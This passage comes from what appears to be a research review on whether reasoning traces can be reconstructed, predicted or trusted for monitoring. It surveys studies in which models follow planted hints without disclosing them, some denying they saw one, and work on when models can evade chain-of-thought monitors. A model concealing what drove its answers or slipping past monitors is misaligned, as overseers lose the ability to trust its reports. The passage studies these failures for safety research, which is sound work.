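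The reconstruction from the right family's response won 57% to 65% of the time for the four training families and 61% for MiMo, which the researchers had left out of training. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the judge, it won 55% to 58% of the time across all five families, and the two judges agreed on 70% of comparisons. The response seems to contain some information about the trace that preceded it, but not much, since the reconstruction from the wrong family's response still won about two comparisons in five. The judges also considered phrasing and notation, so some of the advantage may come from style. Shen and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't identify the cues responsible or show that the reconstruction recovers the target's underlying reasoning.

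### Many traces lead to one answer

Better training can't remove all of this uncertainty, because very different traces can end in the same answer. *FlowBalance* (2026), which presents a training method that encourages varied solutions, gives an example in which the same model reached the correct answer to an AIME 2024 problem both by eliminating coordinates and by describing a hyperbola with trigonometric functions. These are different approaches by the definition in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), which counts two solutions as the same if they share a core mechanism and differ only in wording.

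Traces for the same answer also differ greatly in length. *Learning to Reason* (2025) collected 242,000 mathematics problems that R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had both answered correctly. R1's outputs averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss-120b's about 3,500, so the correct answer alone doesn't indicate which length to expect.

Much of a trace may be unnecessary for reaching the answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports tests in which an outside model tried to give the correct answer after reading only the beginning of a trace. By this measure, more than 30% of the trace was redundant in all eight test conditions, which included R1, and more than 50% in five of them. A reconstruction can omit or replace the redundant part and still lead to the right answer. A worked solution may show the method that succeeded, but it often omits the attempts that the target abandoned, which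 could be what a monitor most needs to see.

A reconstruction model has to make up whatever the answer doesn't reveal. *RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that doesn't train on real traces. It gives a general-purpose model the question and the target's full answer, and prompts it to write a first-person account of the reasoning, including approaches the target rejected, even though the answer may not mention any. If the account is shorter than the answer, the system prompts the model for more derivations, alternatives and checks. Any doubts or rejected approaches in the account may therefore come from these instructions rather than from the target's reasoning.

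Wang and colleagues describe the reconstructed trace as a proxy and do not claim that it is "the target's true hidden computation". They ran the whole system on one MATH-500 problem, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the target, and produced a 1,297-token trace. They also report successful examples with GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3, but they counted a trace as successful if it was well formed and passed automatic checks, and they had no true trace to compare it with. A convincing reconstruction is evidently easy to produce for almost any model that gives answers, so its plausibility is weak evidence that it is accurate.

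### Why a useful reconstruction need not match

Both inversion papers use distillation as a main test. The researchers train a small student model on the reconstructed traces and measure its accuracy on new problems. This is a sensible test of whether hiding traces protects a company's investment, but it can't show that the reconstructions match the hidden traces.

Some reconstructions taught students better than the true traces did. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a Llama student scored 59.6% on MATH-500 after training on R1's true traces and 62.0% after training on reconstructions by the R1-trained inverter, which had no summaries. Shen and colleagues' reconstructions beat the true traces in 10 of 12 comparisons on mathematics and science. With DeepSeek's responses, for example, their student scored 33.2% on MATH-500 after training on reconstructions and 23.0% after training on the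 true traces. These results come from single runs, so small differences may be noise. But any real advantage must come from the ways the reconstructions differ from the true traces, because exact copies would have taught the student equally well.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reconstructions are better training data because they are cleaner. R1's traces contain backtracking and dead ends, while the inverter knows the answer and can go straight to it. But knowing the answer can also do harm. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared two otherwise identical training pipelines and found that the student scored 16.2 percentage points lower on MATH-500 when the model writing the traces was shown the answer. They attribute most of the drop to traces that state the known answer early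 instead of deriving it. Zhang and colleagues' inverter learned from traces that the surrogate wrote without knowing the answer, which may have helped it avoid this habit. Either way, the student's score depends on how useful the text is for training, whether or not the target reasoned that way.

Zhang and colleagues also used an inverter trained on R1 to reconstruct traces for GPT-5.4 mini, whose real traces are hidden, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the reconstructions match the originals. A Qwen student trained on these reconstructions scored 76.0% on MATH-500 and 43.7% on JEEBench. The same student trained on R1's own traces instead scored 72.2% and 43.7%, and a Llama student did better with R1's traces on both benchmarks. Most of the students' gains could therefore have come from R1's way of reasoning, even if the reconstructions barely resembled GPT-5.4 mini's hidden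 traces.

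## Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can

Most of the predictors described so far were separate networks that learned about the target from its text, but the target might predict itself better. A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an outsider trained on the same evidence lacks. If that advantage is large, a separate network will miss things about the target however many examples it learns from. Several kinds of tests for privileged access have produced conflicting results.

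### The self-prediction and cross-prediction test

The standard test comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. It compares a target, M1, with a different model, M2:

1. The researchers record M1's responses to many prompts.
2. They train M1 to answer questions about those responses, such as whether its reply to a given prompt would be an even or an odd number.
3. They train M2 on the same questions and answers about M1.
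4. They ask both models about M1's responses to new prompts and check the predictions by running M1.

Both models have to learn from the same examples of M1's behavior. Otherwise, M1 might predict itself better only because M2 had no examples to learn from. If M1 still predicts itself better, its extra accuracy probably comes from something the examples don't contain. M1 might also be the stronger model in general, so the researchers repeat the test with the roles reversed. If M1 were merely better at the task, it would also predict M2 better than M2 predicts itself.

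Binder and colleagues suggest that a model's advantage in predicting itself comes from self-simulation, though the advantage alone doesn't establish this. In self-simulation, the model works out its reply internally, then computes the property it was asked about. Asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", M1 might arrive at "Fuji" in its middle layers and at "u" a few layers later. M2, the outside model, can take the same two steps, but the first produces M2's completion instead of M1's. On this account, M1 predicts its behaviour by using the machinery that would produce it, without observing its own workings.

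### A self-advantage on short replies

Binder and colleagues trained each model on about 30,000 examples. They then tested it on kinds of prompt that were absent from training, without letting it write a chain of thought before predicting. The questions covered simple properties of mostly short replies, such as the first word, the second character or which of two options the model would choose. Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always names the most common answer. After training, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

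Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples in a separate test of training-set size. GPT-3.5 was an exception, with an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

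In a second experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the new behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have predicted the old behaviour more often, so the result fits self-simulation well.

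Models generally failed to beat the most-common-answer rule when predicting a property of their own long replies, such as the name of a story's main character, the sentiment of a film review or the number of words in the response. Binder and colleagues attribute this to models being unable to simulate that much text in a single pass through the network.

### Explaining internal features

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extended the test from behaviour to the target's internal workings. In one task, the explainer had to describe what a feature responds to, where a feature is a direction in the target's activations that is active on a recognisable kind of text. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". The researchers inserted the numbers that define the feature into the explainer's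 input, as if they were a word.

The target model was Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model scored descriptions of individual features against reference descriptions. Full activations have no reference descriptions, so their score measures how well the description predicts where the activation pattern appears. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

| Explainer | Individual features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
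| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained translation layer | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained translation layer | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The target model explained itself much better than Qwen3-8B explained it, especially when training data were scarce. But Llama-3-8B, a closely related model with different weights, explained the target as well as the target did. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version outperformed it, 57.1 to 43.5. Li and colleagues present these results as evidence of privileged access, but the results show an advantage for the target's model family more than for the target itself.

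Part of a model's advantage in explaining itself comes from sharing a format with the activations being explained. Every explainer received the same activation, but Llama-3.1-70B has a different internal size and needed an extra layer to translate it. First training that layer to align the two models' activations raised Llama-3.1-70B's score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8. An outsider can evidently reduce its disadvantage by learning to translate the other model's activations.

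Two other tasks concerned cause and effect. In activation patching, researchers replace some of the target's activations with activations from a different input and check whether the output changes. For example, they might give the target "Paris is the capital of", insert activations from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the output changes from "France" to "Italy". In the third task, the target answered a multiple-choice question that contained a hint, and the explainer predicted the answer the target would give without the hint. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

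| Task | Target | Target explains itself | Other model explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 |

Shared format can't explain all of these gaps. When the researchers withheld the inserted activation, Qwen's accuracy on its own patching results fell only to 59.9%, still higher than Llama's accuracy with the activation. The hint task involved no activations. Self-simulation could explain both results, because the outputs were very short. To predict its answer without the hint, Qwen only needs to work out which letter it would choose for the plain question.

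### A null result on ordinary behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, applied the same test to a much wider range of behaviour. Their software looks for unexpected responses to realistic prompts, edits each prompt, and measures how often the behaviour occurs before and after the edit. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

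To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether an edit would substantially change a target model's behaviour. They trained each model on 23,944 examples about itself and, in a separate run, on 23,944 about the other. They then tested the models on about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims per target. Neither model predicted itself better than the other predicted it.

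All four trained predictors matched or nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the target's prompt and response but had no training on that target. A capable outsider could apparently infer from the prompt and response most of what the smaller models had learned from thousands of examples.

Karvonen and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues for finding no privileged access when a cue influences the answer. This is correct for that setting but could mislead readers about the original paper, whose main result was that models predict themselves better than other models do. The null result comes from a side experiment on predicting whether a user's opinion, or the follow-up question "Are you sure?", would sway the target model. For the follow-up question, Llama 70B predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%. Both were well above the 50% baseline, so both models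 had learned something about Llama's behaviour, but Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting it.

The disagreement with Li and colleagues is harder to explain, since their hint experiment used the same two models and found a self-advantage. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that a model may have to learn the target's general habits before inside information becomes useful, which would take more data when the behaviour is varied.

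### Similarity as a rival explanation

Binder and colleagues deliberately chose models that behave differently, so similarity could also explain their result. A model may predict any similar model well, and it is most similar to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test to separate the effect of similarity from privileged access.

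They measured each model's preferences in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to two sentences that differ only slightly, one grammatical and the other not. The prompted measure asks the model which sentence is better English. The researchers then calculated how well model A's prompted preferences correlated with model B's direct ones, for every pair among 21 open models, including each model paired with itself. Their analysis amounts to fitting

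correlation(A, B) = β₀ + β₁ × similarity(A, B) + β₂ × [A = B]

where the last bracket is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Privileged access would appear as a positive β₂, a bonus for self-prediction beyond what similarity explains.

The researchers found that models had no special advantage in predicting themselves. Similar models predicted each other better, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities no more closely than expected from similarity alone. The comparison included models that differed only in their random starting weights, which Zhu and colleagues would count as independent. A second experiment on predicting the next word led to the same conclusion.

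Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, so their result doesn't refute Binder and colleagues. The two studies largely agree that models without that training predict themselves poorly. But neither of Binder and colleagues' main experiments rules out that a similar model could predict the target as well as the target predicts itself. GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two models are very different, and a close relative of Llama might have matched Llama's own score. In Li and colleagues' feature-description task, close relatives of the target matched or beat it.

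Self-simulation and similarity can both be true explanations. If a model predicts itself by working out its own reply, a sibling that would give the same reply can predict it in the same way. Whether this counts as privileged access depends partly on how the term is defined. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model with different weights can sometimes have the same advantage, which is what matters in practice when choosing a predictor.

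Strictly speaking, the model in both studies' "self" condition has different weights from the model it describes. Li and colleagues kept the target fixed and trained a copy of it to give explanations. Karvonen and colleagues also trained their model on labels that described it as it was before training. To check whether this change was hiding an advantage in predicting itself, they trained another version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but its predictions were no better.

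### Judging one's own sampling temperature

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from an overlapping group, proposes a stricter definition of introspection. Under this definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same or less computation. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too.

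The researchers applied this idea to sampling temperature. They had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models almost always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a second experiment, the models judged their own sentences no more accurately than those of other models, and overall accuracy was no better than chance.

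The result is good evidence that a plausible self-report can come from the text alone. It is weaker evidence about privileged access in general, because software typically applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores for the next token. The network may therefore contain little trace of the setting for the model to report.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the length and kind of behaviour being predicted. Models predicted themselves better than outsiders did when the answer depended on a few tokens that the model could work out in one pass, such as a character, a word or a letter from A to D. This advantage disappeared in Karvonen and colleagues' study, where the questions were about how often a behaviour occurred across many free-form responses. Binder and colleagues' "Are you sure?" test also required more than one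 step, because the model had to predict both its first answer and its reaction to being challenged.

Some behaviour is also much easier for an outsider to predict. An outsider has little to go on when predicting which animal a model will name next, because that choice is largely an arbitrary habit. It has more to go on when predicting whether a misleading parameter name will cause a coding error, because that depends on how language models tend to behave. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out behaviour that changed for no apparent reason, such as a story's protagonist becoming "Anna" instead of "Sarah" after a small edit. This made the test questions better but may have removed some of the cases where a model would have the greatest advantage in predicting itself. However, they report that their general conclusions hold without their filters.

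Training seems to be necessary for a self-advantage, but not sufficient. Untrained models showed little or no self-advantage in any of these studies, and Karvonen and colleagues found none even after training their models on nearly 24,000 examples. Similarity alone can't explain that result. Qwen and Llama come from different developers, so if similarity always helped, each model should have predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. A more likely explanation is that the text and the training examples contained most of the useful evidence, leaving little for similarity or privileged access to add.

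The size of the gap also depends on the question. In Li and colleagues' hint task, Qwen was 25 points better than Llama at predicting Qwen's exact answer. It was 16.5 F1 points better at predicting whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, a simpler question that is closer to what Karvonen and colleagues asked. When Llama was the target, the gap on this simpler question was only 2.9 points.

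### When the explainer has read the trace

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report another kind of self-advantage in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations written by models from other families did. This is relevant to monitoring because a person or another model could use such explanations.

A model's advantage over an outsider doesn't have to come from privileged access to its own activations. A reasoning model that explains its answer right after giving it may still have its trace in context, and the trace may show which facts determined the answer. An outsider with only the question and the answer would then have less evidence. A fair comparison would give the trace to both explainers or to neither. If the gap closes when the outsider can read the trace, the useful information was in the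 text, where a monitor could also find it.

Karvonen and colleagues ran their target models with reasoning mode switched off, so their null result involved no such difference in evidence. They also trained models to explain their own behaviour in free text. On new cases, these explanations helped weak models predict the targets but misled strong models, because the explanations confidently described specific causes and were often wrong.

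### From short replies to whole traces

The experiments by Binder, Li, Karvonen, Song and their colleagues tested predictions of behaviour, internal features or settings, and none compared a target with an outsider at predicting the target's whole trace. The closest evidence comes from Binder and colleagues, whose trained models failed to predict features of their own long replies, such as how many words they would write or what they would call their main character. A model that can't predict these may also be unable to foresee the course of a reasoning trace thousands of tokens long.

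No outsider can predict a model's next token with lower cross-entropy than an exact copy of the model. But the model has this advantage only because it can run its own network, and the advantage doesn't carry over to answering questions about what the network will do. In the grammar experiment by Song, Mahowald and Hu, models were accurate both when judged by their probabilities and when asked directly, yet the two sets of answers agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa was around 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' direct answers therefore didn't reliably reflect the information in their networks.

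One could test this directly by training the target, a close relative and an unrelated model on the same set of the target's traces. Each model would then predict features of the target's trace on a new prompt, such as its method, its length or whether it abandons its first approach. If only the target did well, that would be evidence of privileged access. If the target and its relative did equally well and the unrelated model did worse, that would suggest the advantage comes from similarity. If all three did equally well, little would be lost by using a separate network as the monitor, at least for those features.

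## Whether the trace reflects the reasoning behind the answer

Even a predictor that matched a target's traces closely might reveal little about how the target reaches its answers, because the traces may not reflect that process. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that traces often diverge from the real decision process. Many researchers assume that traces do reflect it. The paper reports that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI, and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems, treated the trace as a way of making a model interpretable. Researchers disagree partly because they use the word "faithful" in at least three ways.

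### Three meanings of faithfulness

Dependence means that changing the trace would change the answer. Disclosure means that the trace mentions the factors that decided the answer. Correspondence means that the steps in the trace match the steps the network carried out.

Correspondence is closest to what people ordinarily mean by an accurate explanation, and to the definition in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It is also the hardest to test, because nobody has a separate record of the network's reasoning to compare with the trace. Lanham and colleagues call this a key limitation of their work. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) still describes the existing measures as proxies.

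Two simple causal diagrams show how the meanings can come apart:

prompt → trace → answer

trace ← hidden process → answer

In the upper diagram, the prompt affects the answer only through the trace. In the lower one, a process inside the network produces both the trace and the answer. For example, a model asked for 7 × 8 may already have 56 in its activations before it writes "7 × 8 = 56" and then answers 56. The trace may describe the reasoning accurately, but deleting it would not change the answer. If a model instead stored information in its choice of punctuation, the answer would depend on the trace, but the visible argument would not describe the real reasoning.

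A reasoning model has both the prompt and the trace in context when it answers, so its answer can depend directly on the prompt as well as on the trace. How much each contributes can vary from question to question.

### A planted hint and a textbook derivation

In an invented example, a model must choose whether the expected number of tosses of a fair coin until two heads come up in a row is 4, 5, 6 or 8. The prompt also contains a line of metadata that marks 6 as correct. Without the metadata, the model usually chooses 4 and gives 6 as its answer in 10 of 100 runs. With the metadata, it gives 6 as its answer in 90 of 100 runs.

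In those 90 runs, the trace never mentions the metadata and gives the textbook derivation. Let E be the expected number of tosses. Half the time the first toss is tails, which uses up one toss and returns the player to the start. A quarter of the time heads and then tails use up two. In the remaining quarter, two heads end the game. Therefore

E = ½(E + 1) + ¼(E + 2) + ¼ × 2

which gives E = 6.

The mathematics is correct, but disclosure fails because the trace omits the metadata, which raised the rate of this answer from 10% to 90%. Suppose researchers delete the derivation but keep the metadata. If the model still answers 6, dependence fails too. But if they deleted the metadata and kept the derivation, the model would probably still answer 6, because the derivation is enough to settle the question. The result of a dependence test therefore varies with what else is in the prompt.

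Correspondence probably fails as well, since the trace leaves out how the metadata led to the choice of 6, but we can't be sure from the text alone. The metadata may have led the network to search for a derivation ending in 6, in which case the equation would be a real part of the process but not all of it.

The trace would still be easy for another model to predict. The derivation is standard, and each line after the equation follows from it. The metadata matters mainly at the point where the trace takes a route that leads to 6. A predictor that hadn't seen the metadata might give that step a probability of 0.1, compared with 0.9 for one that had, which adds ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, of surprise. If the derivation has 200 tokens with an average surprise of 0.8 nats, the total is 160 nats, so not seeing the metadata raises it by only 1% to 2%, even though the metadata explains the answer.

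### Tests that alter the trace or the prompt

Lanham and colleagues designed several tests in which they change the trace and check what happens to the answer. They intended each test to rule out a particular kind of failure, not to show that a trace is faithful. The table also includes the planted-hint test, which changes the prompt instead of the trace.

| Test | What researchers do | What the result can rule out |
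|---|---|---|
| Truncation or forced early answer | Stop the trace partway and require an answer | If the answer differs from the final one, that the model had settled on it by then |
| Corruption | Insert a mistake and let the model continue | If the answer changes, that the model ignores its trace |
| Filler | Replace the trace with dots | If accuracy falls, that extra computing time alone explains the benefit of a trace |
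| Paraphrase | Reword the trace but keep its meaning | If accuracy holds, that the benefit depends on information hidden in the wording |
| Planted hint | Add a hint to the prompt | If the answer follows the hint and the trace omits it, that the trace mentions every deciding factor |

The main model in the 2023 experiments had 175 billion weights and predates today's reasoning models. It wrote traces because the prompt asked for them, and they averaged four sentences. Having the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier science questions. Replacing the trace with dots gave no gain in accuracy over having no trace, so the model was not relying on extra computing time alone. Paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals on almost every task, so the model was not relying to any large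 extent on information hidden in the wording.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the larger model relied on the trace less because it could often answer without one. Models also depended less on the trace for easier addition problems than for harder ones. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* notes that the models all came from a single proprietary family.

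The amount a trace improves accuracy is a poor measure of how much the answers depend on it. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except AQuA. A trace can change many answers but barely change accuracy if it corrects about as many as it makes wrong.

Corruption tests also have a weakness. If someone inserts "7 × 8 = 54" into a trace and the model still answers 56, it has sensibly corrected someone else's mistake, which gives little information about the traces it writes unaided.

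### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Miles Turpin and colleagues popularized the planted-hint test in 2023. According to Lanham and colleagues, the prompt in that study contained worked examples that biased the model toward a certain answer. The model's answers followed the bias, but its traces contained other reasons for them.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried the same idea on reasoning models in 2025, using multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, the hints swayed the models, but the models often didn't mention them in their traces. Some traces also contain false statements. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models said they saw no hints in a question when they had demonstrably used one.

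*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) measured how often a model's trace omits a hint after the model switches to the hinted answer. Three small Llama and Gemma models received hints that were a professor's opinion, metadata, or black squares beside the suggested option. When the models switched, at least 80% of their traces omitted the hint, for every model, dataset and type of hint. With metadata and black squares, nearly all traces omitted it. The exact rates are uncertain because a judge model decided whether each trace mentioned the hint, and it agreed with the researchers' labels 80% of the time.

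Zaman and Srivastava nevertheless object to calling these traces unfaithful, because any description of a large computation in ordinary language has to leave things out, and a trace may be incomplete without being wrong. They used two tests to check whether the answers depended on the traces that had failed the hint test. The first replaced the trace with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one it changed in about 60%. The second adjusted the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then checked whether the answer it gave without a trace changed. For one Llama model, at least half of the traces that could undergo this test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. The models ranked differently on the two tests, with the Gemma model doing better on the first and worse on the second.

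These results show that a trace can leave out a hint that influenced the answer, even when the answer depends on the trace. The omission still matters because the hint may be the most important fact for someone who needs to know why the model gave that answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. For the Gemma model, with the professor's opinion as the hint, that chance reached nearly 90% with 16 traces, which they take as a sign that the traces were incomplete rather than unfaithful. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of traces whenever mentions are possible at all. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would include a mention 89% of the time, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. A monitor normally has only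 one trace for each action, so the rate for a single trace matters more.

### Answers that settle early

Cutting a trace short and making the model answer immediately shows when the trace stops affecting the answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence to find when the model's answer last changed. Forced answers often flip for a sentence or two and then flip back, so the researchers also smoothed the sequence of answers by counting only changes that lasted.

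For Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight reasoning model, they report that the answer changed in only 32% of cases, averaged over four kinds of task. After the last change, the model wrote 760 more tokens on average. The smoothed results differ greatly between tasks:

| Task | Traces in which the answer never changed | Average tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67% | 867 |
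| Mathematics with numeric answers | 24% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 107 |
| Choosing a software tool | 99% | 856 |

The average of 32% therefore depends heavily on tool selection, where the model almost always kept its first choice. On mathematics, the answer changed in about three-quarters of the traces. The long stretch of reasoning after the last change appears on a wider range of tasks. On three harder benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, models wrote roughly 32–67% of their reasoning tokens after the answer had stopped changing.

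This evidence does not establish that models "decide early." A forced answer is the model's best guess at that moment, and it can be right before the model has good grounds for it. A later check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, but similar checks might change the answers to other questions, so text that made no difference in one run may still be useful in general.

Datta and colleagues partly answer this objection with experiments that stop the reasoning early. They trained a probe on the model's activations to recognise when the answer had settled. Stopping Qwen3-4B when the probe indicated this saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On mathematics, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about four points. Most of the late reasoning was evidently unnecessary, but some of it corrected mistakes.

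The late part of a trace gives a monitor weaker evidence of what produced the answer. The answer no longer depends on that part, so the task itself doesn't penalise the model for writing something other than its actual reasons. The late part can still be accurate, as in the 7 × 8 example, because a model may write down reasons it has already used.

### The argument from necessity

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, a July 2025 paper by Scott Emmons and colleagues, responds to the hint experiments by developing Korbak and colleagues' point about the trace as working memory. Using a hint that states the answer takes almost no work, so the model can do it within one pass through the network and then write a trace that rationalises the result. If the model has to work something out step by step, the trace becomes part of the computation, and the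 steps should be visible in it.

Researchers tested this with hints that the model had to decode. For example, the model might have to convert two letters to numbers, add them, and divide by four, with the remainder giving the position of the answer. Models often followed simple hints without saying so. With complex hints, they chose the hinted option hardly more often than with no hint, and when they did follow the hint, they decoded it openly in the trace. The experiments covered only Google's Gemini models and one complex hint.

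Dhoot (2026) repeated the test on 11 models from six families in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*. Each model answered 60 questions that it could usually get right without help. With simple hints, every model chose the hinted answer, without mentioning the hint, more often than it chose that answer with no hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points.

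Dhoot acknowledges two possible explanations for the low figure for complex hints. The models may have been unable to use a complex hint without working it out in the trace, or they may have tended not to use such hints at all. In a second experiment, Dhoot tested the first possibility separately by writing five kinds of encoded hint at three levels of difficulty and comparing how well each model decoded them with and without a trace. The need for a trace depended on the model as much as on the task. Most of the models needed one to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

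Models that could decode a hint silently usually wrote it out anyway. For every combination of model and task, at least 70% of the traces that followed an encoded hint included it. This is reassuring about current models, but it means much of the disclosure in these tests came from habit rather than necessity. Dhoot suspects that the habit comes from training and warns that further training against monitors could remove it.

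The largest test of the argument is METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, started from Anthropic's test of Claude, in which researchers selected questions that Claude had answered wrongly, added a simple clue to the right answer, and counted how often Claude mentioned the clue when it answered correctly. METR reproduced the results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 within the margin of error. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve or easily guess, and wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. METR classed a clue as needing a trace if the model gave the clue's solution a probability of at most 1% when it had to answer immediately.

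METR scored the traces in two ways. Under the strict standard, the model had to acknowledge the clue in its trace, which is disclosure. Models often failed to do this, even on complex clues. Under the relaxed standard, a trace also passed if it showed every major step of working out the clue, which is closer to correspondence. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that the numbers came from a dream but works through the sum to reach 23, the trace passes only the relaxed standard. Among 21,272 runs with clues that needed a trace, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard, and it wasn't certain about those.

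Even an incomplete trace often showed that the model had used a clue. METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that had not. However, the runs with clues involved problems that the model that wrote the traces had never solved in ten attempts, while the others involved problems it had solved at least once, so o3 may have relied partly on how hard a problem looked.

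METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on clues consistently, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 often ignored them. The very low failure rate is strong evidence about cases where a model used a clue and needed several steps to decipher it, but weaker evidence about factors that influence an answer without needing to be deciphered.

### Failures when the trace is necessary

Such factors are the subject of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, which Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) published in October. They argue that a trace can be necessary for an answer without being necessary for the factor a monitor is looking for. A model diagnosing a patient may need a trace to convert laboratory values into familiar units, yet take the patient's age into account in a single pass at the end. They distinguish four levels of necessity:

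- At level 0, the model may not need a trace at all.
- At level 1, it needs the trace to reach the answer.
- At level 2, the factor can't have its effect separately from the trace.
- At level 3, handling the factor takes a minimum number of consecutive passes devoted mainly to it.

The researchers measured influence by removing one fact from a prompt and sampling many new traces. Let p₁ be the share of runs that give a certain answer when the fact is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. Then

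R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of those answers that the fact must have influenced. In the coin example, R is (0.9 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.89. The true share can be higher, because the fact may also have contributed to answers that the model would have reached anyway. The monitorability score divides the share of traces that use the fact in their reasoning by R, with a maximum of 1. The coin example would score 0. It would count only at level 0, however, because the model could answer 6 with no trace.

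The clearest failures came from Qwen3-8B on a set of thyroid cases, each with 22 facts about a patient and ten possible diagnoses. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either fact. The model couldn't have reached these diagnoses first and rationalised them afterward, which was the original explanation for unfaithful traces.

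A further experiment tested whether the facts had influenced the answer after the trace was written. The researchers took traces that the model had written without one of the facts and found the earliest point at which its answer had settled. They held the trace and its stored activations fixed, inserted the fact into the prompt and read the answer immediately. Under these conditions, sex had only about 7% of its total effect, and the thyroxine field about 14%. Most of the influence must have come through the writing of the trace, which places these failures at level 2. Zaman and Srivastava had similarly found that planted hints could affect an answer through a trace that never mentioned them.

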